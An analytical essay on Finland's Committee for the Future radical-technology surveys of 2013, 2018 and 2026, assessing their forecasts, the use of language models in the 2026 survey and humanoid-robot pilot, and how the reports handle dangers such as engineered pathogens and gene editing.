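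The claim about prediction is also weak. The model uses maturity scores in place of probabilities. Much of the evidence of progress came from the same Facebook group that had helped to find the technologies, and its members, who had joined to share news of breakthroughs, were likely to report them. A proper test would also have followed some technologies that narrowly missed the list in 2013, to see whether they progressed more slowly.

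Linturi's own text is more careful. He checked the hundred technologies separately and found advances that the group had missed, as well as whole fast-moving fields that it had not followed. He also expected some of the promising technologies to disappoint.

### The second survey: objectives and professions

For 2018 the committee wanted, as well as a ranking, 100 legislative objectives that would make the technologies easier to adopt and 100 professions of the future for which Finland should train people. Linturi and Kuusi found 200 professions. The project consulted trade unions, ministries and research institutes to find the objectives and professions. They are sorted by the 20 networks, with an average of five objectives and ten professions for each.

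Vähämäki opened his preface by calling the book "perhaps the most important book ever written about radical technologies". Parliament's summary, reproduced in the online catalogue Global Trends and Future Scenarios Index under *Societal Transformations 2018 to 2037*, is nearly as bold. It forecasts that several of the technologies will each have a greater impact by 2037 than the Internet and smartphones. The forecast has a date, but checking it would require an agreed measure of impact.

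The first survey already had a passage on legal barriers for each network, a forerunner of the legislative objectives. For passenger transport, Linturi and colleagues wrote that "the division between car rentals, taxi traffic and public transportation should be revised" so that everybody could afford shared driverless cars. For 3D printing near the customer, they thought that "product liabilities should be redefined". For robot deliveries, they noted that the law did not yet allow robotic traffic on public roads. In the 2016 foreword, Vähämäki announced that the next survey would turn such remarks into a systematic list.

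Finland loosened the first of these rules. The Act on Transport Services, in force since July 2018, brought the rules for several kinds of transport into one law and opened the taxi market to more competition. But this doesn't show that the survey caused the reform. Anne Berner, then transport minister, pushed it through as part of a wider programme of deregulation and digital services, and driverless cars were a minor reason at most.

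A hundred laws is also an odd target. The committee chose the number before anybody knew how many laws stood in the way, so the length of the list is no evidence of the need for reform. The professions are harder still to use, because an education ministry planning courses would need to know roughly how many people each profession will employ, and when.

According to Vähämäki's preface, the first part of the 2018 volume presents the committee's own report and results, and the objectives appear both in the researchers' text and in a statement that the committee prepared. The committee therefore took more responsibility for these objectives than for the 2013 ranking.

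### Artificial intelligence under other names

In the surveys, big data led in 2013, artificial intelligence appeared by name in 2016, and neural networks led in 2018. This is only a rough outline of the rise of AI, and the survey results are messier.

Open data and big data ranked first in the list weighted for Finland and second worldwide, behind dense processors. None of the 100 entries of 2013 has artificial intelligence in its title, but its methods appear under other headings. Linturi and colleagues name machine learning and natural language processing among the techniques of big data, and their sources for that entry include articles on deep learning and on IBM's Watson as a future doctor. Under automatic speech recognition and translation, which ranked 29th worldwide, they report that neural networks had cut speech recognition errors by more than 30 per cent. Pattern recognition ranked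 25th, emotion recognition by robots 36th and predictive analytics 66th.

In 2016 AI got its own chapter, "Artificial intelligence (AI) and algorithmic reasoning", but as part of a review of news rather than as a scored technology. The chapter takes up about six pages, while the sections on energy technology and on measurement and telecommunications have fourteen each. Page counts are a crude measure, but they don't suggest that Linturi saw AI as the main story that year.

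By 2018 neural networks led by 285 points. Part of the jump came from relabelling, because the technique had been spread over at least five entries and now had its own, with effects in all 20 networks. But the jump also reflected a real change. Between the surveys, neural networks took over speech recognition, image recognition and machine translation, and a sorting of news links would naturally have grouped these fields together.

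The surveys' best prediction was ranking neural networks first in 2018. The raters gave them the top mark for acquiring information and for work, the areas in which most people met AI after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. But by 2018 most lists of important technologies had AI at or near the top, so almost any consultant would have told the committee the same. Ranking dense processors first worldwide in 2013 was perhaps the less obvious success, since developers of neural networks later needed such chips in enormous quantities.

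### Driverless cars

The first survey's most detailed forecast is for passenger transport. At the time, Finns owned nearly three million cars. Linturi and colleagues calculated that about a million shared robot cars, run together with public transport, could pick up anyone who needed a car in less than three minutes, even in the rush hour. They estimated the savings at €10–20 billion a year. They wrote that experts and manufacturers expected the technology to be ready for mass production by 2020, and that carmakers had promised to sell self-driving cars to consumers between 2018 and 2020. They added that "there are no technical problems in the transfer period", because the cars had been designed to drive in normal traffic.

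By the end of 2020 nobody could buy a driverless car. Google's project, which the survey describes at length, became the company Waymo, and in October 2020 it opened a driverless taxi service to the public in the Phoenix area. It has since expanded to other American cities, including San Francisco and Los Angeles, and Baidu runs a similar service in Chinese cities such as Wuhan. The other pioneer in the survey, the start-up Cruise, had offered in 2014 to fit a highway autopilot to certain Audis for $10,000. General Motors bought Cruise in 2016. One of Cruise's cars dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco in 2023, and General Motors stopped funding the robotaxis at the end of 2024. Finland has had trials, mostly with slow shuttle buses, and the private car with a driver is still the normal way to travel there.

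The dates, which Linturi and colleagues had repeated from the carmakers without adjusting them, were therefore wrong. The form was largely right, since driverless transport arrived as a shared service before it arrived as a product to own. The forecast of cheap laser scanners also held up well. Linturi and colleagues noted that the scanner on Google's car cost $70,000 and ranked cheap scanners 28th in the world. Chinese manufacturers now sell car scanners for a few hundred dollars. Dealing with rare and strange situations proved harder than making sensors cheap, and it took much longer than Linturi and colleagues had assumed.

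The surveys also anticipated that robotaxis would probably offer door-to-door service in 2030. They already do in parts of some cities, but Finland will not have a million of them by then.

Between the two surveys, driverless cars rose from tenth place to second. They had been promised for 2018 to 2020, but those years then passed without one going on sale. The two ranks are hard to compare because the method changed. But neither method accounts for missed deadlines, so a technology that is repeatedly delayed can keep its points as long as investors stay interested.

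### Faster than the survey implied: solar power

Solar energy ranked 11th globally in the 2013 survey. The English edition gives estimates of yearly growth from 2014 to 2030 for technologies already on the market, and puts solar energy in the class of 5 to 15 per cent. A higher class, above 15 per cent, meant a market at least eight times as large by 2030.

The world's solar capacity grew more than tenfold in the ten years after 2014, so it passed even that threshold well before 2030. However, panels became so cheap that the market grew more slowly in money than in capacity, and the editors did not say which they meant. Their comparison between technologies is harder to defend. They put interfaces controlled by body movements in the higher class and named Microsoft's Kinect camera as a leading product, but Microsoft stopped making it in 2017.

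In 2014 Linturi and colleagues thought it possible that by 2030 people could chat on the web in their own languages, at least if they spoke one of the main ones. Microsoft released a preview of its translator for Skype that December, and Google began moving its translation service to neural networks in 2016. Phones and earphones now translate speech during a conversation. The forecast came true years early, although Microsoft closed Skype, the product on which it was based, in 2025.

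### Stalled: augmented-reality glasses

The survey ranked glasses that lay information over the wearer's view fourth for the world and third for Finland, above cloud computing and solar energy. Linturi and colleagues wrote in 2014 that Google Glass or something like it would "be probably common in 2030". Google stopped selling the consumer version in January 2015 and withdrew the version for companies in 2023. Microsoft has also stopped making its HoloLens headset. For most of the period after the survey, the technology did not catch on with the general public. Glasses with a camera, loudspeakers and an AI assistant have sold much better in the last few years, and a few models include a small display, so the forecast could still come true.

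3D printing of goods, ninth on both lists, had the more ambitious forecast. Linturi and colleagues cited an estimate that the industry would grow to more than a trillion euros, and they thought that by 2030 its effect on Finnish industry and retail could exceed that of the Internet in 2013. Manufacturers print aircraft parts, dental aligners and hearing-aid shells, but shops do not print the goods they sell, and the world market for printers, materials and printing services is tens of billions of euros at most.

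### How far a ranking without probabilities can be checked

Suppose the 2013 survey had given an 80 per cent chance that self-driving cars would be on sale to consumers by 2020. Forecasters usually grade such a prediction with the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. Since no such cars were on sale by 2020, the forecast would have scored 0.64, while a forecast of 20 per cent would have scored 0.04. Averaged over many forecasts, the scores show whether a forecaster's confidence is justified. A rank of tenth or a total of 670 points can't be graded in this way, because no event would prove it wrong.

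The order of the ranking can be checked. If the method works, the technologies near the top in 2013 should have spread further by 2026 than those near the bottom, and broadly they have. Cloud computing, solar energy and DNA sequencing were near the top, while nanoradios and levitating nanomaterials were at the bottom. But this is an easy test to pass. Maturity counted double in the multiplier, which favored products already on sale, and it was easy to guess in 2013 that cloud computing would spread further than levitating nanomaterials. There were still misses near the top. Drugs that prevent dementia came 19th, and doctors still have none, although newer Alzheimer's drugs slow the disease somewhat.

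The survey acknowledged that its top-ranked technologies were mostly familiar. It recommended that companies look at options few people had noticed yet, and gave three examples: a "material radar" that identifies substances at a distance, small drones, and treatments that slow ageing. Drones have since become widespread. The material radar has not become an everyday tool, and no regulator has approved a drug for slowing ageing in people. One success in three is respectable for long shots, but three cases are far too few to judge the method by.

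The wording of the entries also allows a check on the forecasts. The English edition often uses "probably", "possible" and "might", and readers take "probably" to mean more than even odds. It used "probably" for augmented-reality glasses and only "it is possible" for translation, but translation has done far better so far. Anyone could collect all such phrases about 2030 in a few days and, at the end of that year, count how often the "probably" forecasts came true.

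A technology can also succeed for reasons its forecasters did not have in mind. Remote work ranked third worldwide, and it did become ordinary. But Linturi and colleagues described strangers who organise themselves online, as in the development of the Linux operating system, and whose payer need not know them. In 2020, office staff instead began doing their usual jobs from home because of a pandemic. Judged only by name and rank, the forecast was a success, but its description of remote work was mostly wrong.

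Omissions are the hardest errors to see, because a missing technology has no score that could later prove wrong. None of the titles of the 100 entries in the 2013 survey mentions gene editing or messenger-RNA vaccines. Researchers had shown in 2012 how to use CRISPR, now the best-known tool for editing genes, and the first therapy based on it won approval in 2023. Messenger-RNA vaccines reached the public in December 2020, just within the survey's 2020 deadline for technologies to be on the market.

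## The 2026 survey, made with generative AI

The 2018 survey took so much human labour that few parliaments could repeat it every other year. The committee had been interested in handing some of the work to AI since the method began, but this became practical only with large language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT. In 2024 the committee piloted this on a single technology, the humanoid robot. The full survey of 100 technologies followed in 2025–26.

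### The trial on humanoid robots

The pilot was published as a 272-page book, *Humanoid robots from now to 2040's* (Björkroth, Jussila and colleagues, 2025). It was meant to anticipate how humanoid robots would affect society and to find out whether generative AI could reduce the human labour in the method without lowering the quality that people alone had reached in 2018. According to the project page, EPTA's *AI-assisted technology foresight*, the committee also wanted to learn how best to use retrieval-augmented generation, in which a program looks up passages in a collection of documents and a language model answers from them.

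The method's heavy dependence on Linturi also worried the committee, which hoped that a research institution could take over his expertise. Researchers from the Disruption Lab and the Futures Research Centre at the University of Turku answered its call for proposals and worked with him. Höyssä is also one of the five authors, so the people who tested the new version of the method included its inventor and an adviser to the committee that commissioned the work.

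They chose humanoid robots because a tentative scoring had suggested that the technology would mature quickly and have large effects. They defined a humanoid robot as a machine with hands and two legs that can work in nature and in buildings made for people, use human tools, take spoken instructions and carry out tasks without being programmed for each one. After reviewing eleven manufacturers, including Tesla, Boston Dynamics and the Chinese firms Unitree and Fourier, they wrote a general description of the technology to compare with the 20 functions of society.

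AI then came in at three points.

1. The researchers refined the descriptions of the 20 functions so that a language model could work with them.
2. They had the models list possible effects of the robots on each function, over several rounds.
3. They had the effects evaluated systematically by rules of thumb.

For the second step, the researchers used OpenAI's GPT o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Language models tend to give the most familiar answer to an open question such as "How will robots change health care?", so they gave the two models the method's framework and had them look for links between the robot and the particular goals of each function. The researchers describe this as forcing the AI to adopt a perspective, and they attribute most of the success to the framework. The models also suggested improvements to their own instructions.

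People chose the questions, revised the instructions in a series of workshops and decided which results mattered. In his foreword, Vähämäki stressed that the AI had been a catalyst rather than a replacement and had not written the report for them. He also reported that, with the AI, outlining the effects took a fraction of the time experts would have needed to read the sources and hold joint workshops.

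### What the pilot found about robots

The researchers expected the effects to appear over the next five to twenty years, first in manufacturing and logistics and later in almost every part of society. They thought manufacturers might eventually build about as many humanoid robots as cars, which would make the robots cheap enough for small firms and for household jobs such as cooking or walking the dog.

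The models' lists for manufacturing included mass unemployment among less-skilled workers, customised products without expensive retooling, illegal goods made by robots, electronic waste, and "new social classes based on robot ownership and control". Their lists for remote impact included better links for isolated regions, emotional attachment to robot avatars, anonymous crime and new capabilities for terrorists. The researchers saw a common danger in many of the lists, a split between people who benefit from the robots and people who have no access to them. They also concluded that the robots would help several challenger regimes, such as remote services, the sharing economy and decentralised production.

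The policy part is organised by field, from education to the environment, and deals mainly with harm. Its most useful points concern choices that are hard to reverse. Early purchases can tie a country to one supplier's system for decades, which the researchers compared to Finland's choice of the F-35 fighter. They asked what Europe would do if robots built elsewhere followed values their owners could not inspect or change. They also warned that essential services must keep running if the robots fail.

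These are sensible questions, but most of them address "policymakers" in general. The analysis is best read as a list of things to think about, since the researchers said they did not mean it as a prediction.

Foresight researchers normally use "weak signal" for an early, observable hint of change, such as an odd new product or a strange court case. The study's glossary instead defines weak signals as the potential future impacts of emerging technological capabilities, and its summary recommends that readers pay attention to the "weak signals identified by AI". An item generated by a language model is a hypothesis with no observation behind it yet, and calling it a signal makes it sound like evidence.

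### How far the pilot supports its claims

Björkroth and colleagues concluded that carefully guided AI models in many cases identified effects more comprehensively than experts had in workshops using the same method.

The claim of comprehensiveness is plausible, since a language model can produce dozens of possible effects in seconds, as readily for the fifteenth function of society as for the first. But a comprehensive list is of little use to legislators if the important effects are buried among trivial or impossible ones. The list includes both the unemployment of factory workers and the waste from worn-out robots, and somebody has to decide which deserves a law. That was the purpose of the third step. The researchers thought that AI could also evaluate the ideas it had produced, but a model that judges ideas from a similar model probably shares its blind spots.

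The comparison with 2018 is also uneven because the raters then had 100 technologies to cover, whereas in the pilot the whole effort went into one. Some of the added depth would have come from that narrower focus even without AI. To separate the two causes, one group of experts and one AI-assisted group would have to analyse the same technology in the same number of working hours, and judges would have to rate the results without knowing which group had produced them.

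The researchers reported two weaknesses in the survey. Early rounds concentrated on benefits and direct consequences, and the models' output covered harm and systemic risk only after the researchers wrote instructions asking for it. This matters for a committee that wants to hear about dangers, because the AI's coverage of them depends on whether someone asks for it. The output also varied between rounds, mostly in format and length. The researchers considered this variation minor and manageable, but took it as a reason for clear quality-control rules.

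Small slips in the published text show how hard it is to check a long document. The English summary defines humanoid robots as "primate-like, bipedal machines". The Finnish summary uses *kädellisiä*, which must mean "having hands" here but is also the ordinary Finnish word for primates. The definition in the English introduction is correct. A later passage gives "proficiency and its proof" as an example of a technology, although it is the name of one of the 20 functions of society. Neither slip affects the conclusions, and a human translator could have made both, but they remained in the opening pages of the 272-page book, which more people read than any other part.

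### From one technology to a hundred

In the same foreword, dated May 2025, Vähämäki proposed using AI to update the whole list of 100 during 2026. He expected the update to provide fresher information, earlier warning of weak signals and estimates that readers could compare across sectors.

The pilot had tested AI on only one part of the method, assessing the effects on society. The new survey also required finding the technologies and judging how mature they were. According to EPTA, AI developed enough during the pilot to take on this search too, using deep research mode. In this mode, a chatbot breaks a question into parts, runs many web searches, reads the results, searches again to fill gaps, and after some minutes writes a report with references. In 2018, the search had depended on the volunteers in the Facebook group.

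The survey, *Societal transformations 2026–2045*, has the same five authors as the pilot. It is committee publication 2/2026. EPTA's project page gives the number as 2/2025, which appears to be a mistake. Björkroth and colleagues used generative AI in most steps and again had two goals: to update the picture of which technologies are most likely to change society, and to see how far AI could support the entire process "under explicit analytical constraints".

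The constraints are mainly fixed reference texts. Each of the 100 technologies has a written description, which served as the reference for gathering evidence about it. Each of the 20 functions also has a description, used to anticipate the technologies' effects. Written criteria govern the scores for maturity and impact. In outline, the AI took a technology's description, collected relevant sources, and assessed the technology's maturity against the criteria. Each technology was then compared with the description of each function, which gives 2,000 pairings, as in 2018.

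Fixing the texts in advance is a good idea because without them a model might treat "health care" as hospitals in one answer and as fitness apps in the next, and the scores would not be comparable. The 2018 survey relied on the same two people settling every score for consistency, while the 2026 survey relies on the written reference texts, which outsiders can read, criticise and reuse.

It also biases the results, because a search that starts from a description of a promising technology will mostly find material that fits the description. Deep research mode makes this worse in one respect, since companies and their admirers write far more web pages about a new product than its critics do. Instructing the model to look for failed trials, cancelled projects and rival explanations would counteract the bias, much as the extra instructions in the pilot brought out the harmful effects of robots.

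The 2026 survey also describes technologies differently, calling its 100 entries "bottleneck-oriented technology bundles". A bottleneck is a technical, economic, institutional or practical obstacle that holds back progress in several places at once. Each entry collects the solutions that could remove one obstacle, and its importance depends on how much that obstacle blocks. The 2018 survey already grouped technologies partly by the obstacles in their way, but the new wording puts the obstacle first.

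The survey sorts its 100 entries into twelve groups and summarises the results twice. One summary goes through the 20 functions of society and describes how technology may shift the balance between the dominant regime and its challenger. The other goes through the twelve groups. The first would be more useful to a civil servant in the transport ministry, and the second to an engineer.

### Two thousand pages for machines

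The survey has a summary of about 90 pages and more than 2,000 pages of appendices. The appendices contain the actual results and are designed "first and foremost to be read by AI systems", though people may read them too.

| Attachment | Contents |
|---|---|
| 1 | Table of the anticipated impact of the 100 technologies on the 20 functions |
| 2 | Each technology in detail, with sources, an assessment of maturity and the fields it should affect |
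| 3 | The anticipated effects again, arranged by function of society |
| 4 | The descriptions of the technologies that guided the search for evidence |
| 5 | The descriptions of the functions that guided the assessment of effects |
| 6 | The scoring criteria for maturity and impact |

The 2026 survey is easier to check than the earlier surveys. A reader can take a single score from Attachment 1, find the reasoning in Attachment 3, follow the sources in Attachment 2 and compare the result with the criteria in Attachment 6. The structure is uniform so that a person or a program can find related material without reading everything.

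The survey's length makes it hard to check. At three minutes a page, reading 2,000 pages takes 100 hours, and checking whether the sources support the text takes far longer. The five authors could have divided this work, but a member of Parliament will not do it. In practice, people will use the appendices by asking chatbots about them.

Linturi built one such chatbot, the Radical Technology Inquirer GPT, using a ChatGPT feature for making and sharing customised versions. Anyone with a free account can use it, and users can ask it for instructions. The committee's website also offers the appendices as a data package with instructions, so that people can build their own version with another company's model.

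Chatbots of this kind usually work by retrieval, the technique the committee had wanted to learn about in the pilot. A program cuts the documents into passages and indexes them by meaning. When a user asks a question, the program picks the passages that seem closest and gives them to the language model with the question, and the model writes an answer. This works well for "What could cheap sensors do for home care?", because the answer is in one or two places, but badly for "Which technologies have the weakest evidence?", because a good answer requires reading all 100 entries and the program fetches only a few passages. The problem was evidently known, since the survey states that the AI needs a map of how the material is organised, and the package includes one.

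They also warned that the quality of the answers varies between models even when the documents and instructions are identical. At the time of publication, free accounts could use only the chatbot's basic thinking mode. The authors considered this enough for exploring the content but recommended extended thinking for deeper questions. Two committee members could therefore get different answers to the same question if only one of them had a paid subscription.

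An answer from the chatbot is even further from the committee's position than the commissioned survey is, because a language model has paraphrased an analysis that the authors made with the help of a language model. Neither the authors nor the committee has seen the answer. Anyone citing the survey in a speech or memo should use the chatbot to find the right page and then quote that page.

### The three technologies at the top

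The committee reported that three technologies should change value creation most over the 20 years: global broadband, cooperating multi-agent AI, and trustworthy AI systems.

Global broadband ordinarily means fast Internet access anywhere on Earth, a goal that satellite networks such as Starlink have brought closer. Multi-agent AI consists of several AI programs that divide a job and share their results. One might search for information, another write code and another check it. Trustworthy AI is a looser term, which an expert group set up by the European Commission used in 2019 for systems that are lawful, ethical and robust.

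Unlike in 2018, the top three include no technology with one obvious industry, such as the driverless car. All three are general-purpose technologies that almost every function of society could use, as one would expect from a method that looks for obstacles shared by many fields. For example, poor connections hold back both remote health care and remote schooling, and doubts about reliability keep AI out of hospitals, courts and power stations.

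Trustworthy AI is a strange entry because trustworthiness is a quality that a system has or lacks, whereas the other two entries describe things that engineers can build and switch on. If the entry is there because a lack of trust is the bottleneck, its high place means that a great deal depends on solving that problem. A reader who skims the list could easily mistake it for a sign that somebody has solved the problem or soon will.

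Two of the three entries also depend on the expectation that organisations will hand much more of their work to AI. If that doesn't happen, both will have been ranked too high. The 2018 survey had the same weakness with driverless traffic.

The Committee for the Future's *Pöytäkirja TuVP 18/2026 vp* (2026), the minutes of its meeting on 17 April, records that members received a draft programme for the launch event on 27 May, though there was no quorum when they reached that item. At a later meeting, according to the committee's *Pöytäkirja TuVP 20/2026 vp* (2026), they agreed to hold a morning coffee for newspapers' editorial writers before the survey came out. So the committee wanted the press to discuss the results, but receiving a programme for the launch does not mean that members endorsed the survey's ranking.

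### What would show that the scores are reliable

A survey made with generative AI can go wrong at several points. The 2026 survey's second aim, to find out how much of the work AI can do, depends on distinguishing between these points.

References are the easiest part to check. A language model can invent a source, but with deep research mode the more common problem is that the page exists but doesn't support the sentence that cites it, or is a press release presented as a finding. In a week, a student could check 100 randomly chosen references to estimate how often this happens. If none are faulty, the true share of bad references is very probably below 3 per cent. If ten are faulty, roughly a tenth of all the references are, and users should treat each one accordingly.

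Repeatability is even easier to test, and here AI has a real advantage over the 2018 workshops. Nobody could have reassembled the same 88 people to see whether they would reach the same view, but a model can score the 2,000 pairings ten times. The spread of the results would show which places in the ranking are stable and which depend on a single run. In the 2018 ranking, one changed score could move a technology two places. The pilot's researchers called the variation they found minor, but they were describing format and length, and scores can vary even when the wording is stable.

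A model can give the same wrong answer every time, so the comparison with human raters matters most. It is also the hardest to arrange. The earlier surveys are on Parliament's website in English, so the models' training data may well include them. If an AI rater's score for neural networks then matched Linturi and Kuusi's, the model might only be reproducing their book. A fair comparison would use technologies that were not in the earlier lists, and the experts would record their scores before seeing the model's.

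Language models helped to produce a ranking in which AI took two of the first three places. The most likely explanation is that AI really is the most important technology of the period, and human raters had already put neural networks first in 2018. But the models learned from a web full of excitement about AI, surely including some of their makers' own publicity. Running the scoring again with models from several companies, and with descriptions that leave out the words "artificial intelligence", would show how much of AI's lead comes from the label.

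## How the technology surveys handle dangers

The surveys' scores count benefit and harm alike, so readers have to look for dangers in the text. The dangers most worth looking for are engineered pathogens, autonomous weapons, mass surveillance and concentrated power, the failure of critical systems, and loss of control over AI. The committee's series discusses engineered pathogens at some length in a 2020 report on genetic engineering, in which the hired author and the committee each wrote about misuse.

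### Weapons, surveillance and breakdowns

In the English edition of the first survey, Linturi and colleagues list 100 technologies and 20 functions of society. None of the titles contains the words "risk", "threat", "accident" or "failure". One technology title openly names a weapon: "High-performance lasers, wireless power transfer, laser weapons" (p. 137), which got one star out of four. One function is "National defense and antiterrorism" (p. 40). Technologies that would suit a surveillance state have milder names, such as "Human recognition systems" (p. 64) and "Capturing and content searching of personal life" (p. 66). A title is weak evidence of what an entry contains, but it shows which use the authors mainly had in mind.

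By 2018 no function was named after defence, and the nearest was "safety and security". Its top scores go only to technologies that help crowdsourced security to challenge the present system. A weapon that picks its own targets and strengthens a national army can therefore get no more than 5 points for that use, however many people it might kill. State surveillance is also limited to 5 points under "power structures", because it would strengthen the opaque power that Linturi and Kuusi treat as the old way of doing things. Their focus on change that comes from challengers is sensible for transport or energy, but it misses much of the danger from weapons and surveillance, which comes from governments that already hold power.

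The surveys' usual remedy for fragile systems is to decentralise them, with local energy reserves, food and manufacturing. This would help a town through a power cut, but many of the challenger regimes, including driverless transport and digital payments, also run on shared software and networks. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers and disrupted airlines, hospitals and banks on the same day. A method that scores each function of society separately has no obvious way to record a failure that affects many of them at once.

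### Gene editing in 2014 and 2018

In 2014 the entries closest to gene editing had titles that describe a product or a research tool: drugs based on genetically modified organisms (p. 54), the artificial cell (p. 113) and modified organisms that produce materials (p. 116). All three got three stars. In 2018 genome editors had their own entry, number 60, followed by cell modelling and synthetic biology, which means writing partly or wholly new DNA into an organism.

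Linturi and Kuusi listed threats under the 20 transformations of society. A danger specific to genome editors, such as a virus made more contagious, therefore had no fixed place and could appear under health care, food, security or none of them.

The committee did ask about risks in another study from the same year, *Gene technology* (2018), which drew its material from open hearings that spring on subjects including bioethics and growing food from air and electricity. The committee asked each expert to explain the risks as well as the benefits and to recommend policy. The study was organised by application, which is more useful for regulating novel foods than for assessing weapons, because experts don't come to hearings to present weapons as applications.

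### The genetic engineering report of 2020

The next study, *Development of Genetic Engineering in Different Areas of Application 2018-2020* (Linturi 2020), is a 26-page report that began with a question from Finland's Board for Gene Technology. The Council of the European Union had asked the Commission to examine how EU law dealt with new genomic techniques, and the Commission collected information from the member states. The board, which coordinated Finland's answer, asked the committee whether it had considered the subject since 2018.

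Linturi wrote *Geeniteknologian kehitys 2018-2020 eri merkitysaloilla* (2020) from news that the Facebook group had collected. He dated the Finnish manuscript 9 March, two days before the World Health Organization called COVID-19 a pandemic. In September the committee added a preface with the names of all seventeen members under it, and described it as their joint view (p. 5).

Ten short sections cover the technologies and their uses under the same four headings: Background, Recent events, Foresight and New sources. There is no heading for risks, but five of the ten Foresight passages end by mentioning a danger.

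Some of these passages do explain how harm could happen. Someone could order pieces of a pathogen's DNA from several companies and join them together (p. 13). Companies can refuse to write parts of known pathogens if DNA writing remains a service, but not if people buy cheap machines of their own (p. 13). Home cell culture would let amateurs make their own drugs, and Linturi thought that policing them might be as hard as policing computer virus writers (p. 16). He also wrote that "malicious or negligent development work cannot be prevented" (p. 24).

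The contrast between services and home machines is the most useful idea in the report, because it identifies a point at which somebody could still intervene. Several of the largest DNA companies had been screening orders against lists of dangerous sequences since 2009, under a voluntary agreement. Parliament could have asked a ministry whether Finnish buyers used companies that did not screen, or whether screening should be compulsory, but Linturi did not recommend asking either question.

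His main example is much weaker. He wrote that a group of students ordered pieces of anthrax from several services and combined them into "functional Anthrax" for a student project (p. 13), but did not say who they were or where they studied. The story is hard to believe because the anthrax bacterium has a genome of more than five million letters. The artificial genome of the gut bacterium *E. coli* that Linturi reported as a recent breakthrough (p. 18) has about four million, and a specialist team in Cambridge took about two years to make it. Perhaps the students assembled a fragment, or only showed that the companies would accept the orders. The committee nevertheless repeated the story as fact in its preface, writing that the students had made "a functional disease" (p. 6).

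In January 2018 virologists at the University of Alberta reported that they had rebuilt the horsepox virus, a relative of smallpox, from DNA fragments bought by mail order. This case was well documented and would have been a better example of an extreme risk than anthrax. Anthrax kills people who inhale its spores but hardly ever passes from one person to another, so an attack would be a local disaster. Smallpox spreads between people, and now that it has been eradicated, most of the world has no immunity to it. Linturi wrote of "viruses and bacteria produced for the purpose of terrorism" (p. 24) without distinguishing between these two kinds of danger.

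Linturi made a smaller error on p. 14, where he wrote that the first birth after a mitochondrial DNA transfer took place in the United Kingdom. That child was born in Mexico in 2016, and the first British births became public only in 2023. Linturi, a futurologist, was working from news links, and the report describes no workshop or review by biologists, who would probably have questioned the anthrax story.

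Linturi's warning about pollen also needs correcting. Researchers had used pollen to carry a gene editor into plants, and he concluded that people could now alter wild plants "even over long distances" and that nobody could prevent it in practice (p. 24). The researchers worked with maize and other crops. In the maize version, the pollen's own DNA, including the editor, disappears from the offspring, so the editing stops after one generation.

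The report omits a relevant example, the gene drive, which is a genetic change designed so that nearly all offspring inherit it and it spreads through a wild population. In 2018, researchers at Imperial College London used one to wipe out caged populations of malaria mosquitoes within about a dozen generations. Releasing a gene drive in the wild might do great good but might be impossible to reverse.

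### Five questions for the 2020 report

| Question | Linturi's text | The committee's preface |
|---|---|---|
| Named? | Yes: terrorism, criminal use, negligent work (p. 24), lost genetic privacy (p. 12) | Yes: criminal use, lost privacy (p. 6), altered genes spreading in nature (p. 7) |
| How it would happen? | Partly: mail-order DNA, home machines (p. 13), home cell culture (p. 16), pollen (p. 24) | Repeats Linturi's examples (p. 6) |
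| Likelihood or severity? | Only that risks from bioterrorism, among others, will increase (p. 24) | None, but asks "What are the extremes?" (p. 6) |
| Could it be undone? | Not discussed | Not discussed |
| Action? | More expertise and investment, lighter rules (pp. 10, 26) | A permanent European foresight capacity (p. 7) |

The likelihood row omits Linturi's judgements about the size of risks, which he made almost only where he found the risks small. He wrote that restrictions "on account of minor risks" would prevent Europe from keeping its expertise (p. 10), and he passed on a proposal to relax the rules for protein grown in closed tanks because the risks were low (p. 20). He called the risk that DNA with six or eight letters could spread in nature "completely inexistent" (p. 18). Such DNA needs building blocks that ordinary cells cannot make, so the risk is probably tiny, but nobody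 can know that it is zero. For terrorism, he gave only the direction in which the risk was changing, not its size.

The report does not discuss reversibility, although many of its cases raise the issue. One is the birth in China of the first gene-edited children, who could pass the changes on to their own children (p. 14). Linturi treated it as an event that shocked scientists.

He also expected genetic privacy to "unavoidably crumble" as households acquired cheap DNA readers (p. 12). People can't change a leaked genome as they can a stolen password, and it also reveals a good deal about their relatives. Yet his recommendations listed the limited availability of genetic data for research and health care as a problem to solve (p. 10). Both views can be right, but anyone who holds both should give the reader some idea of who may use the data and for what.

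### Whether expertise is the only defence

Linturi argues that nobody can control criminal use of the tools because they are becoming cheap and easy to use. Society must therefore be able to detect and respond to attacks and accidents, which he says is possible only in a country where many people work with the technology. He concludes that Europe should loosen its rules, because strict ones drive these people away.

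The middle of the argument is strong, and events soon supported it. Linturi's new sources included a trial by the German company BioNTech of a messenger-RNA treatment for melanoma (p. 23). By the end of that year, BioNTech and Pfizer had a COVID-19 vaccine based on messenger RNA. A country with no such researchers would have had to wait for others. But the pandemic also shows the limits of responding to a danger after it appears. The World Health Organization estimates that almost 15 million more people died in 2020 and 2021 than would be expected in normal years, even though a vaccine was developed in under a year.

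The beginning is too absolute. Controls that stop most people are still worth having, because there are few skilled and determined attackers and every obstacle stops some of them. Chinese courts sent the scientist who edited the children's genes to prison in December 2019, a few months before Linturi finished his text. The prison sentence came too late to protect the children, but it may well have discouraged imitators.

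The last step does not follow from the others. The rules that Linturi most wanted to relax concern plant breeding and food (p. 10). Plant breeders are experts in problems such as drought and blight, so loosening the rules on their work would do little to help a hospital recognise an engineered virus. Someone could consistently support both easier approval of gene-edited wheat and compulsory screening of DNA orders, and probably should.

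The committee was more careful than its author here. It presented the claim that broad use is the only countermeasure as "Linturi's core message" (p. 6) and did not adopt it. The committee itself asked whether organisms kept indoors should have more flexible rules, and how to weigh unintended environmental damage against intended benefits outdoors (p. 7). These are the right questions for a crop regulator, but none concerns an engineered pathogen, and the committee asked no ministry to do anything about one. The preface, written six months into a pandemic, does not mention COVID-19.

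### The study of technology in the pandemic

The committee also applied the RTI to the COVID-19 pandemic in a Finnish study, *Pandemiateknologiat* ("Pandemic technologies"). According to the committee's foreword to Linturi's *Towards a Better Future* (2021), the study was to examine how technology had helped fight the disease and how the pandemic had influenced technological development (p. 5).

The method skips the events between its first and last years, so asking how a shock changes technology was a useful addition. In 2020, video meetings spread in weeks after years of slow growth, and nobody could have predicted the date from a maturity score. Studying what an actual catastrophe sped up could help later raters think about timing.

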